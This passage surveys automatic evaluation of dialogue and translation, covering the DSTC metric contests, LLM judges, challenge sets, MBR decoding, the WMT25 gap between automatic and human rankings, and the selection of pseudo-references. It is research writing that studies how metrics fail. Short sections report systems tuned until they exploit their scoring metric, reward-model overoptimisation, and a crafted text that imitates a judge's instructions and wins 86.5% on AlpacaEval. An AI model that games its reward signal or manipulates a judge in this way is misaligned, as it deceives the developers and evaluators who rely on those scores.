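Three editions of the Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of contests for dialogue researchers, included a contest for metrics. The table compares the best team's metric with the organisers' baseline by their Spearman correlation with human ratings, averaged over the qualities rated.

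| Contest | What the metrics scored | Teams | Best team | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSTC10, 2021–22 | replies in English | 9 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| DSTC11, 2023 | replies in three languages | 4 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| DSTC11, 2023 | conversations in three languages | 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| DSTC11, 2023 | reworded English replies | 5 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| DSTC11, 2023 | reworded English conversations | 3 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
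| DSTC12, 2025 | conversations, ten qualities | 2 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

These numbers do not form a trend, because the conversations, the qualities and the languages changed each time.

### DSTC10: good on known data, worse on new data

Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems*, gave the teams 14 existing datasets for development and tested the metrics on five hidden ones. They barred teams from training metrics directly on human scores because they expected such metrics to overfit their training data. For two of the hidden datasets, four annotators rated replies from a human writer, a program that picked replies at random, and up to eight chatbots of very different strength.

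The winning team combined seven smaller metrics, and the next two teams also combined metrics, with weights learned from data. The baseline averaged a score for the reply's similarity to the previous message and a score for its probability under a language model.

All nine teams did worse on the hidden data. The winner's score fell from 0.39 to 0.30, and Team 7's, which was far ahead in development at 0.52, fell to 0.02. The organisers attributed the general drop to the different data, which they called challenging. But their baseline rose from 0.14 to 0.18, so the hidden data was not harder for every metric. Part of the teams' lead over the baseline in development probably came from fitting their metrics to the 14 known datasets. The overview does not describe Team 7's method, so the cause of its drop is unclear.

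The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) treats the contest as support for Yeh and colleagues' findings that combining metrics helps and that researchers need metrics that carry over to unseen data.

The translation metrics were of little help in a side test from the same contest, in which seven annotators compared three chatbots' replies to offensive messages. BlenderBot 2 won 44% of its comparisons, GPT-3 won 27% and a fine-tuned DialoGPT won 18%. BERTScore gave the three almost the same score, between 0.831 and 0.836, and BLEURT narrowly ranked DialoGPT first.

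### DSTC11: other languages and other wordings

Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, set two tasks. The first required a single metric that worked in English, Chinese and Spanish, and the second required one that still worked when a program or a translator had reworded English conversations without changing their meaning. The test conversations included some with ChatGPT. For the English ratings, the organisers relied on a pool of crowdworkers used for such tasks, because agreement between annotators was close to random without it.

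Team 4 won three of the four rankings. It combined scores from ChatGPT prompts with several metrics built on XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual model that COMET uses. It chose the weights using part of the rated development data. The team also found that adding machine-translated conversations to the training data could make its metrics worse, so it used a reference-free version of COMET to keep only the best translations.

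The highest figure, 0.69 for whole conversations, averages the three languages equally, although the Spanish test set had only three conversations. Team 4 and the baseline both scored 0.808 on those. With English and Chinese alone, Team 4's average falls to 0.62, but its lead grows because the baseline averages only 0.35.

On reworded English conversations, the baseline beat every team, scoring 0.48 to Team 4's 0.30. This test had only 59 conversations, so the margin of error is at least about 0.2 for each quality. Another team's model gave every reply the same score for grammar, a problem also seen with LLM judges in translation, so the team submitted random numbers for that quality.

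### DSTC12: ten qualities of a whole conversation

For DSTC12, undergraduates chatted with a randomly assigned chatbot for about 15 turns on a set topic, such as finding an apartment or asking for help with late homework, then filled in a survey. The 120 test conversations date from late 2024 and involved six chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama 3, and models from Mistral and Cohere. Mendonça and colleagues allowed entrants to use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, to encourage methods that did not depend on prompting the largest commercial models.

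The baseline used a short prompt asking Llama-3-8B to score each quality from 1 to 5. Team 1 tried both trained scorers and prompts, and used development data to choose the method for each quality. Team 2 prompted a Qwen model with a description of what each score level meant. The table gives Spearman correlations with the students' answers.

| Quality | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
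| Overall | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Non-repetition | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Talent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Capability | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Skill | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Trust | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Official mean, ignoring minus signs | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.136 |
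| Mean with minus signs | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.090 |

The official score ignores the sign of each correlation because a team might have scored a quality on a reversed scale. This gives all three entries credit for skill scores that correlated negatively with the students' ratings and would mislead a developer who used them. Counting the signs lowers every entry's mean and puts Team 2 ahead of Team 1. With 120 conversations, random scores would average about 0.07 on the official measure, and each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.18, so the order of the three entries could easily be due to chance.

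Some of the low correlations may come from the definitions in the baseline prompt, which did not always match the ones the students used. For proactivity, the students' definition was about moving the conversation along different topics, while the prompt's was about anticipating the user's needs. For curiosity, the students rated how much the chatbot tried to get to know them, while the prompt's definition was about exploring the topic further. The prompt's definitions of skill and talent were also worded almost identically.

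Mendonça and colleagues found that all three metrics favoured the Mistral model relative to the other chatbots, while the students ranked it significantly lower. They think this is probably why correlations fell so much from the development data to the test data, but they do not explain why the metrics favoured it. A developer who checked one of these metrics against the other two would have missed the error, because all three favoured Mistral.

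DSTC12 shows that a small model with a simple prompt does not reliably measure these qualities. It is weak evidence of what a strong judge could do, because only two teams entered and the rules excluded large models. The same six participants produced and rated all 120 test conversations, about 20 each, so one participant's habits could affect a sixth of the data. There was also no second rater to compare the metrics with.

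### Studies with stronger judges in 2026

Four studies from 2026 used larger or newer judges, and their results range from almost no agreement to very high agreement.

*MultiTalk* (2026) reports the highest correlation between a judge's scores and human scores. In its benchmark, a speech model plays one participant in a real recorded conversation of several people, often a meeting. The conversations last 33 minutes on average. A program inserts the model's words into the transcript, and a judge model scores its contribution. On 100 samples, 20 from each of five speech models, Google's Gemma-4-31B as judge had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with human scores, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had 0.85.

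In Zhang and Traum (2026), *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, two people and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rated single replies in 20 conversations. Each conversation had three candidate replies, one from the original human speaker and two from chatbots with an assigned personality. The average Pearson correlation between a person's ratings and a model's ranged from 0.29 to 0.54 across the pairs, compared with 0.44 between the two people. For BLEU it was at most 0.15. Zhang and Traum conclude that the models closely match human judgment. But the study had only 60 replies and two human raters, one of them an author, so it can show only that the models are not obviously worse than a second human rater.

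In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six language models write counselling sessions in the style of motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two raters with a background in clinical psychology scored 120 sessions. The automatic judges were GPT-5-Nano, from OpenAI, and GLM-5, from another developer. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the judges' scores and the raters' scores.

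| Quality | GPT-5-Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a resolution | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Psychological depth | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Adherence to the method | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Naturalness | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Empathy | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Züfle and colleagues compared model judges with participants' own reports. In each of 1,636 recorded conversations, two strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered a survey, which the researchers used to compute a success score. The best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal working from the audio, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.32 with that score. Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.28 from the transcript.

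The same study includes 200 calls to book or change a flight, with either a human agent or one of four voice assistants. When asked which of two calls handled the task better, people agreed with the majority of the other raters 84% of the time. The best judge agreed with the majority 65% of the time, no better than a rule that always picks the shorter call.

### What could explain the spread

The judge's strength can't fully explain the range of correlations, because Qwen3.5-27B was at both ends, with 0.85 for contributions to meetings and 0.28 for conversations between strangers.

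Those two tests covered very different ranges of quality. In *MultiTalk*'s benchmark, the five speech models averaged between 2.5 and 13.2 points out of 100, and two of them scored below 1 on the Chinese conversations. A judge can get much of that ranking right by recognising contributions that failed almost completely. In the conversations between strangers, 1,510 of 1,636 fell into the middle band of success. When Züfle and colleagues paired only the most successful conversations with the least successful, the best judge picked the right one 94% of the time, though choosing the longer transcript was right 83% of the time. No judge reached 70% on ordinary pairs.

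A narrow range of scores also affects the empathy result. The experts' average empathy scores for sessions from two of the six models were 4.97 and 4.95 out of 5, and the judges' averages for GPT-5-Nano's sessions were 4.90 and 4.98. When almost every score is a 5, a correlation depends on a few exceptions. The near-zero correlation therefore shows only that the judges did not pick out the same exceptions as the experts, and doesn't prove that they can't recognize empathy.

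This explanation is less convincing for adherence to the counselling method. The two experts agreed well on it, at 0.79 where 1 is perfect, yet neither judge got above 0.17. The judges did better on progress and depth, which may be easier to follow in a transcript, whereas adherence requires knowing what a trained counsellor would do at each point.

In DSTC12's second task, on detecting unsafe replies, scores also varied with the quality being judged. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best entry scored 0.96 at detecting replies that violated a written list of hazards, such as encouraging violent crime. The best score for detecting replies that might break a local custom or law was 0.51.

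Who does the rating also matters. The human raters in *MultiTalk* and *StoryMI* assessed other people's conversations, as a judge does. The strangers and the DSTC12 students rated their own conversations and may have had reasons for their ratings that don't appear in a transcript. But the judges still did badly on the flight calls, where outside raters agreed with one another, so missing information about the participants is not the only problem.

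These explanations are hard to separate because each study changed the task, the quality being rated and the raters all at once. A cleaner test would have participants and onlookers answer the same question about the same conversations, then compare one judge's ratings with those of both groups. It should also include the largest commercial models of 2026, which none of these four studies used as judges.

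### Why translation researchers know more

The Twitter dataset alone gives dialogue researchers 400,000 ratings, ten for each of 40,000 replies, but these cover only the relevance of replies by chatbots from 2017. For whole conversations, DSTC12 could offer 185 rated examples for development, while BLEURT had well over 100,000 translation ratings to train on.

The dialogue ratings are also hard to combine. Raters judged relevance in one dataset and coherence or engagement in another, on scales of two to five levels. GRADE and USR scores matched one dataset's coherence ratings well and FED's poorly, and Yeh and colleagues suspect that the two sets of raters understood "coherence" differently. WMT has changed its protocols too, but MetricX could still be trained on ratings from more than one of them.

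The dialogue contests are smaller and less continuous than WMT, which compares dozens of metrics and repeats its baselines from year to year. DSTC's metric contests went from nine teams to two, and DSTC12 replaced the earlier baseline with a prompted model, so the official scores don't show whether metrics have improved.

Dialogue also has no shared error scheme like MQM. With one, annotators could mark contradictions, ignored questions and invented facts, and their disagreements could be about particular sentences instead of general impressions. Such a scheme would still miss a lot, because a conversation without errors can be dull.

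## How learned metrics fail, and what happens when systems are tuned to them

A low correlation shows that a metric's scores differ from human ratings, but not why. The metric may consistently miss one kind of error, as BERTScore tends to miss a wrong language name. It may be accurate for German news but much less so for medical texts or for Bhojpuri. It may also work well until developers use it to train a system or choose its outputs, because this favours outputs that the metric overrates. A good correlation on an ordinary test set doesn't rule out any of these problems, so researchers test for them separately.

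### Challenge sets

A challenge set tests whether a metric detects a particular kind of error. A typical item has a source, a reference, a correct translation and an incorrect one, and the metric passes if it scores the correct translation higher. Researchers often summarise the results with the formula for Kendall's $\tau$, counting passes as concordant pairs (*C*) and failures as discordant pairs (*D*).

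An item for "Non parliamo italiano." might have "We don't speak Italian." as the reference, "Italian is not a language we speak." as the correct translation and "We don't speak Spanish." as the incorrect one. BLEU, chrF and METEOR all fail this item.

Chantal Amrhein, Nikita Moghe and Liane Guillou published ACES, a test set for translation metrics, in 2022. Its 36,476 items span 146 language pairs and cover 68 kinds of error, from altered characters to mistakes that take real-world knowledge to notice. No metric from that year's WMT contest was best on every kind of error. Many relied too much on overlap with the reference and too little on the source.

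Several research teams contributed new challenge sets to WMT in 2025. Lavie and colleagues conclude from them that metrics still give high scores to fluent text with the wrong content, behave erratically on very poor translations, and show a systematic gender bias.

A metric can be tested for gender bias using only correct translations. English "the doctor" can refer to a man or a woman, but in many languages the translator must choose a masculine or feminine form. If the text doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, both forms are correct and a metric should score them about equally. GAMBIT+, one of the 2025 sets, applies this test to job titles in 33 language pairs.

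A challenge set doesn't show how often real systems make an error. A metric that ignores wrong numbers can still rank systems correctly if all of them copy numbers reliably. A metric can also pass an item by scoring the correct translation only slightly above the incorrect one. If it deducts less for a wrong city than for a harmless rewording, it will still misjudge many translations in practice.

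### New subjects and new languages

Supervised metrics learn from ratings of particular kinds of text, which in the early years of WMT were mostly news. In 2024, Vilém Zouhar and colleagues tested whether this training carries over to medicine. They collected MQM ratings of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs and compared each metric's accuracy on them with its accuracy on WMT data. Metrics trained on ratings lost much more accuracy than string-matching metrics and metrics that use language models but are not trained on ratings. The trained metrics had evidently learned something specific to WMT's texts as well as something about quality in general.

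Languages with little training data cause a similar problem. One of the 2025 challenge sets found that metrics agreed poorly with human judgments in these languages. Lavie and colleagues tested how well evaluators recognise complete failures, including in Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri, where systems often wrote the wrong language or dialect. The table gives the F1 scores for both. These scores are optimistic because each evaluator used the cut-off that gave it the best results on the same data.

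| Evaluator | English–Egyptian Arabic | English–Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 84% | 58% |
| Translation-only sentinel | 80% | 54% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% |
| Source-only sentinel | 76% | 18% |

The Arabic percentages overstate how well the evaluators performed. The source-only sentinel, which cannot tell a good translation from a bad one, scored exactly 76%, as did many other evaluators. A program would get the same score by calling every translation a failure if about 61% of them were failures. In Bhojpuri, the translation-only sentinel beat both GPT-4.1 and COMET-22. Some systems had mixed languages in their translations, which is noticeable without the source or the reference.

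WMT's organisers did not trust trained metrics for Bhojpuri and Maasai, so their automatic ranking for those languages used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts whole words. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) also reports human scores. In Bhojpuri, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on both chrF++ and the human scores. In Maasai, the system ranked first by chrF++ came sixth in the human ranking. But hardly any Maasai output was usable, and systems often produced Swahili instead. The best system averaged 9.8 points out of 100, a professional human translation averaged 9.6, and annotators' scores correlated at only 0.17. These ratings make it hard to tell how much of the disagreement was due to the metric.

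### Choosing translations by their score

A translation system can produce many candidate translations of one sentence, and a metric can choose among them. In reranking, a reference-free metric scores every candidate against the source, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference and lets the candidates serve as references for one another. If *Y* is the set of candidates and *u* the metric, it chooses

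$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in Y}\; \frac{1}{|Y|-1}\sum_{y' \in Y,\; y' \ne y} u(y, y')$$

The idea is that a candidate similar to most of the others is probably a good translation, since random mistakes differ from one candidate to the next. In this invented example, the metric hardly notices a wrong language name:

| Candidate | Scored against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
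| A: We don't speak Italian. | – | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B: Italian is not a language we speak. | 0.80 | – | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| C: We do not speak Spanish. | 0.90 | 0.82 | – | 0.86 |

MBR decoding chooses C, the only wrong translation, because its wording lies between that of the other two. If the metric deducted another 0.15 whenever the language names differed, C would fall to 0.71 and A only to 0.775, so MBR decoding would choose A. A weakness that matters little when the metric scores one translation at a time can therefore determine which translation is chosen when the metric is used to compare several.

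Picking the candidate with the highest score also favours candidates that the metric overrates by chance. Suppose 26 candidates are equally good, and the metric's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 26 such errors averages about two standard deviations above zero, so the winning score will be about 10 points too high on average. With more candidates, the winning score tends to rise even if the translations do not improve.

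MBR decoding can still be useful. In 2022, Markus Freitag and colleagues found that people preferred translations chosen with BLEURT to the same system's usual output. MBR decoding can also reveal a metric's weaknesses, and Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich looked for COMET's weaknesses this way in the same year. They used COMET to choose among many sampled translations between English and German, and found that it was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. Retraining it with artificial examples of these errors did not fully remove the weakness.

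Training a system on a metric's scores can expose stranger failures. In 2023, Yiming Yan and colleagues trained translation systems on several metrics and found "universal translations", fixed texts that got high BLEURT scores regardless of the source or reference.

In 2024, Geza Kovacs, Daniel Deutsch and Markus Freitag used human ratings to check how much of the apparent gain from MBR decoding was real. The metric used to select the translations overestimated their quality, and so did other neural metrics that were not used in the selection. A researcher who tunes a system to MetricX and then reports a better COMET score may therefore be reporting an improvement that people would not see.

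### The automatic and human rankings of 2025

WMT's 2025 translation contest shows how this can affect a benchmark. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* ranked systems by AutoRank, which for most languages combines two scores from LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) with one each from MetricX-24, xCOMET and CometKiwi. For each metric, the organisers subtracted the median system's score and divided by the difference between the best score and the 25th-percentile score, so that one very poor system would not compress the differences between the others. They averaged the five results for each system and rescaled the averages so that the best system got 1 and the worst got a score equal to the number of systems.

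Automatic metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter translation model from Tencent, first in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Human raters gave it the best average score of any machine system only in Korean. In Japanese, it shared ranks 8 to 12 with 79.9 points, almost 6 behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Icelandic, it was fifth and more than 14 points behind Gemini.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the training of Tencent's system may explain the difference, because Tencent had used scores from xCOMET and a GEMBA judge as the training signal. AutoRank included a smaller version of xCOMET and two judges with a GEMBA prompt. Other entries fell similarly, and at least some of them had used metrics in training or reranking. In2x was second in AutoRank for Japanese, but the raters put it in ranks 9 to 16. Claude 4 rose instead. AutoRank placed eleven of the rated machine systems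 ahead of it for Russian, but the raters put it in ranks 3 to 5.

These comparisons do not separate the effect of tuning from other differences between the systems. Better evidence comes from Lavie and colleagues, who found that COMET-22 agreed more closely with people when they left out the systems most likely to be tuned. Three other metrics of the same family were among the ten that improved most. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong system despite its fall in rank. It won in ten language pairs among the smaller, openly released systems, though its automatic scores exaggerated its strength.

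The largest disagreement was in Egyptian Arabic. The table shows the preliminary AutoRank, two of its five components and the later human score.

| System | AutoRank (1 is best) | CometKiwi | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 0.658 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 0.650 | 73.3 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 2.6 | 0.645 | 73.9 | 3.2 |
| Command A, contest version | 4.0 | 0.621 | 75.4 | 34.6 |
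| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 0.552 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.5 | 0.534 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 8.3 | 0.533 | 80.0 | 74.0 |

CometKiwi ranked these seven systems almost exactly backwards. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books, instead of the Egyptian dialect the task required. CometKiwi's input does not specify the target language, so a good translation into the wrong kind of Arabic can get a high score. This could happen even if no system had been tuned to CometKiwi, but tuning a system to such a metric would not reward it for choosing Egyptian.

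The prompt for the judge, GPT-4.1, did name the target language, which seems to have helped. GPT-4.1 and people gave their highest scores to the same five machine systems. But GPT-4.1 scored Shy-hunyuan-MT only 0.7 points below the last of the five, DeepSeek-V3, while people scored it more than 50 points below. Averaging GPT-4.1's scores with the others was enough to hide the top five's lead.

AutoRank also determined which systems people would rate. The organisers picked about 18 or 19 systems for each language pair, with some priority for the smaller open ones. The rest kept their automatic rank as the official result, so if AutoRank underrated one of them, no human rating could correct the mistake.

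### Chatbots tuned to a scoring model

Chatbot developers have the same problem when they train a system to earn a higher score from a reward model. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as this training continues. Collecting human ratings at every step would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised answers against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. If the small model had more training data or more parameters, the answers could improve further before the large model's score fell. The experiment cannot show when people would have noticed the decline, because the large model only stood in for them.

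Misleading an LLM judge doesn't require training a model. In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues wrote a single text that answered no question but imitated the layout of the judge's instructions. When they submitted it as the answer to every question in the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval, it reached a win rate of 86.5%. Any human rater would have noticed the repeated text after two or three questions.

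### Fluent Russian in place of Kazakh

Kanojia and colleagues encountered a similar failure by accident while building machine-translated references, or pseudo-references, for WMT in 2026. They used seven models, with up to five prompts each, to produce up to 26 candidate translations for each of 3,277 documents in 16 language pairs. MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL scored the candidates without a reference. Under their first selection rule, they ranked each document's candidates by MetricX and by CometKiwi and kept the one with the best average rank.

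A language-identification program then flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were correct Indonesian that the program had mistaken for Malay, so the real number was 145. Three target languages accounted for most of them:

| Target language | Documents | Wrong language chosen | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 198 | 63 | Ukrainian |
| Kazakh | 198 | 54 | Russian |
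| Armenian | 198 | 14 | Russian |

All three languages have a neighbouring language with far more training data. Similarity between the languages cannot be the whole explanation, because Kazakh is a Turkic language, unrelated to Russian, and Armenian has its own alphabet.

The metrics give low scores to some text that isn't in the target language. In a test by Kocmi and colleagues, CometKiwi-XL gave human references an average of 0.55 and untranslated copies of the source only 0.23. A fluent Russian translation can still score well when the user wanted another language, because it conveys the meaning of the source and a metric that isn't given the target language has no basis for penalizing it. MetricX-25 takes the target language as input, but Kanojia and colleagues used the previous version.

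One document, a transcript of film dialogue, shows how they solved the problem. The best-scoring candidate was in Russian, with a predicted error of 1.65 from MetricX, and a Kazakh candidate had 2.58. All three metrics preferred the Russian one, so no change in their weights would have helped. The final selection rule therefore subtracts a penalty from each candidate's score:

$$F(c) = z(c) - 3\,p(c)$$

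Here *z* is the MetricX score, reversed so that higher is better and standardised across the document's candidates. *p* is the language identifier's confidence that the text is in a wrong language, or 0 if the language is right. The Russian candidate had a *z* of 0.82 and a *p* of 1, so its final score was −2.18, and the Kazakh candidate won with 0.71.

With this penalty, no translations were flagged as being in the wrong language. Using an MBR-style comparison instead to choose among the top three left 87 flagged, since several candidates in the same wrong language raise one another's scores. Having GPT-5.5 correct every chosen translation left 19, of which 18 were the misidentified Indonesian. But GPT-5.5 changed more than 98% of the documents, although fewer than 5% had the fault.

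### What the raters thought of the chosen translations

WMT's raters later scored the final selection, which no longer contained any detected wrong-language text. Its quality depended heavily on which model had written the chosen translation. The selector had kept translations by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for 4,912 segments, and these scored within about two points of the six strongest systems in the contest. Translations by open models, kept for 2,541 segments, scored 14 to 17 points behind those systems. The two groups of segments were about equally hard, since Gemini's contest entry averaged 82.8 points on the first and 82.5 on the second.

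The table compares the average error that MetricX predicted for each model's candidates with the human score of those that were chosen.

| Model | Predicted error (lower is better) | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |
| Tower-Plus | 9.51 | 63.9 |
| Aya Expanse | 12.53 | 67.1 |
| EuroLLM | 13.03 | 62.6 |

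TranslateGemma received the best MetricX score of any model, but human evaluators scored its chosen translations about 25 points below those of GPT-5.5. Each model's human scores come from different documents, so the gaps between models are approximate. Both TranslateGemma and MetricX come from Google, and Kanojia and colleagues warn that the models may have been tuned on the same families of metrics used to choose among them, though they did not test this.

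Missing context may also have contributed to the gap, which was largest for spoken documents, at about 24 points. The metrics scored these one utterance at a time, while human raters could watch the video and see when a translation that was correct for a line in isolation was wrong for the scene.

The language penalty appears to have improved quality indirectly. In Armenian and Kazakh, it shifted most of the selection to GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which wrote in the right language more often. The resulting references were only 1.2 and 3.1 points behind the strongest systems, respectively, but those in Belarusian were still 9 points behind.

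Despite their faults, the pseudo-references worked well for ranking systems. Kanojia and colleagues used them to score the contest's systems with chrF, then compared the resulting ranking with the human ranking. On the 1,363 segments that also had a human translation from scratch, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.83 when chrF used the pseudo-references and 0.82 when it used the human translations. A poor reference lowers every system's score, and the ranking changes only if some scores fall much more than others.

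That condition did not always hold. GPT-5.5 had written 23% of the references, and it got the highest chrF score but ranked eighth with the raters. The comparison also covers only one metric and six language pairs, none of which include Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Over all 16 pairs, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.63, but there were no human references to test whether using them would have raised it.

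### Remedies and their limits

The simplest precaution is to test a system with a different metric from the one used to tune it. Lavie and colleagues warn developers against evaluating with any metric that played a role in training. But Kovacs and his co-authors' results show that switching to another neural metric is not enough. Neural metrics are often trained on the same ratings and built from similar language models, so they can overrate the same translations. chrF, a string-matching metric, is less likely to share these errors, but string matching can miss real progress. In Freitag and colleagues' MBR experiment, for example, the translations that people preferred scored worse on BLEU, which also matches strings.

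Developers can also tune to several metrics at once, since a translation that exploits one may not exploit the others. Kovacs and his co-authors found that people rated MBR translations higher when an ensemble of metrics had chosen them than when a single metric had. This approach has limits, since AutoRank combined five scores and a system trained on metrics closely related to some of them still came first almost everywhere. Adding a weaker metric may not help either. Kanojia and colleagues found that, on the 2025 data, a weighted combination of their three metrics agreed slightly less well with the human ranking of systems than MetricX alone.

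A language check takes little compute and almost eliminates one serious error, output in the wrong language, if the identifier can tell the languages apart. Kanojia and colleagues' program penalised correct Indonesian. The identifier that Kocmi and colleagues used often labelled Serbian in Latin script as Croatian or Bosnian, but recognised the same texts as Serbian after they were converted to Cyrillic. Telling Egyptian from Standard Arabic requires an identifier that distinguishes dialects. A language check also doesn't detect other faults, so the final set of pseudo-references still contained weak translations.

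The WMT organisers can at least prevent a metric's errors from affecting which systems people evaluate. For 2026, they planned to drop automatic selection and have people rate every system except obviously bad outliers.

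## Why benchmarks still need human evaluation

Having people rate almost every system costs WMT far more than running a program over the output. The argument for paying that cost has three premises:

- A metric's score is evidence of quality only where somebody has checked that the metric agrees with people.
- That agreement changes with the systems, the languages and the kind of text.
- Developers increasingly tune their systems on metrics.

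If all of this is true, a benchmark that ranks new systems needs new human ratings of their output. But some of these premises are weaker than others, and human ratings also have serious faults.

### What an unchecked score can show

Some checks need no human ratings. Garland and Berger's damaged practice set could show that a judge overlooked missing words, and a language identifier can count outputs in the wrong language. But these checks cover only the faults their designers thought of. They also can't show how much worse a wrong city name is than a clumsy phrase, because that depends on readers.

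A metric can rank systems well and still be a poor guide to improving them. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) found that ROUGE agreed well with human judgments of whole question-answering systems but gave many correct answers low scores. Crowdworkers judged 76% of 1,455 different answers correct, but about three quarters of those correct answers had a ROUGE score below 0.5. A developer could raise the ROUGE score by rewording answers that were already correct, or fix wrong answers without raising it.

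Human ratings have to meet the same standard, since a score isn't good evidence just because a person gave it. Professionals and crowdworkers, for example, have ranked the same translations in different orders.

### Whether an old check still holds

The clearest sign that metrics' agreement with human ratings changes came in 2025, when chrF overtook COMET-22. Newer trained metrics also did poorly on that year's data. Kanojia and colleagues compared these metrics' rankings of translation systems with human rankings in seven language pairs. The average Kendall correlation was 0.29 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for CometKiwi-XL and 0.12 for xCOMET-XL. On single translations, the three metrics' correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.17 to 0.55, depending on the language pair.

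*North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge on the 2026 WMT test set instead of xCOMET and MetricX, because those metrics no longer correlate well with human evaluation. Developers could discover this only by comparing the metrics' scores with recent human ratings.

Strong LLM judges have ranked translation systems well on data from 2022, 2025 and 2026, so they will probably do so again in 2027. This makes this premise weaker for judges than for trained metrics. But COMET also performed well for several years before 2025, although on fewer languages.

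Kanojia and colleagues had only the previous year's human ratings to help them judge their pseudo-references for 2026. The translations that people rated best in 2025 had averaged 83 to 99 points out of 100, and their average predicted error from MetricX was between 4.0 and 8.3, depending on the language pair. The pseudo-references chosen for 2026 had a predicted error of 4.0, so they seemed about as good. When people rated the new translations, however, the pseudo-references written by open models specialised in translation scored 14 to 17 points below the strongest systems. Kanojia and colleagues had warned that the two test sets were not directly comparable, but they had no better evidence before the new ratings.

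### Whether tuning makes the ranking unfair

In 2025, the WMT organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use reranking or MBR decoding. The human ranking later placed several metric-tuned systems much lower. Chaganty and his co-authors describe an older case from a summarisation contest. Developers optimised their systems for ROUGE until the scores were indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, but people's ratings had hardly improved.

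Not every system is tuned this way, and developers can tune to human ratings too. A reward model trained on old ratings may teach a system to please raters without making it more useful. New ratings offer some protection because developers cannot see them before submitting their systems, but this protection is weaker on a website that collects votes continuously. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that developers can game such rankings by testing systems privately first.

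Together, the premises support having people rate a sample of each new system's output. They do not show that people must rate all of it, or that a benchmark should ignore metrics.

### The case for trusting the metric

People disagree about single translations, and human evaluations are often small because raters' time is expensive. Suppose again that system X is 2 points better than system Y, and that the difference between their ratings on one segment has a random error of 28 points. With 100 rated segments, X gets the higher average rating only 76% of the time.

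A metric can score 10,000 segments cheaply. Even if it is as noisy as the human ratings and favours Y's style by 1 point, it will put X ahead almost every time, which makes it a better guide than the unbiased ratings. But if it favours Y by 3 points, it will put Y ahead almost every time, and scoring more segments will only make the wrong result look more certain. The developer needs human ratings to find out how large the bias is.

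*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* measured the effect of such bias on real translation systems. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true difference between two systems 95% of the time. Intervals computed from GEMBA's scores alone were very narrow and contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. GEMBA may still have picked the better system in many of the remaining cases, because an interval can also miss the true difference when the metric exaggerates it.

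### Have translation metrics reached human parity?

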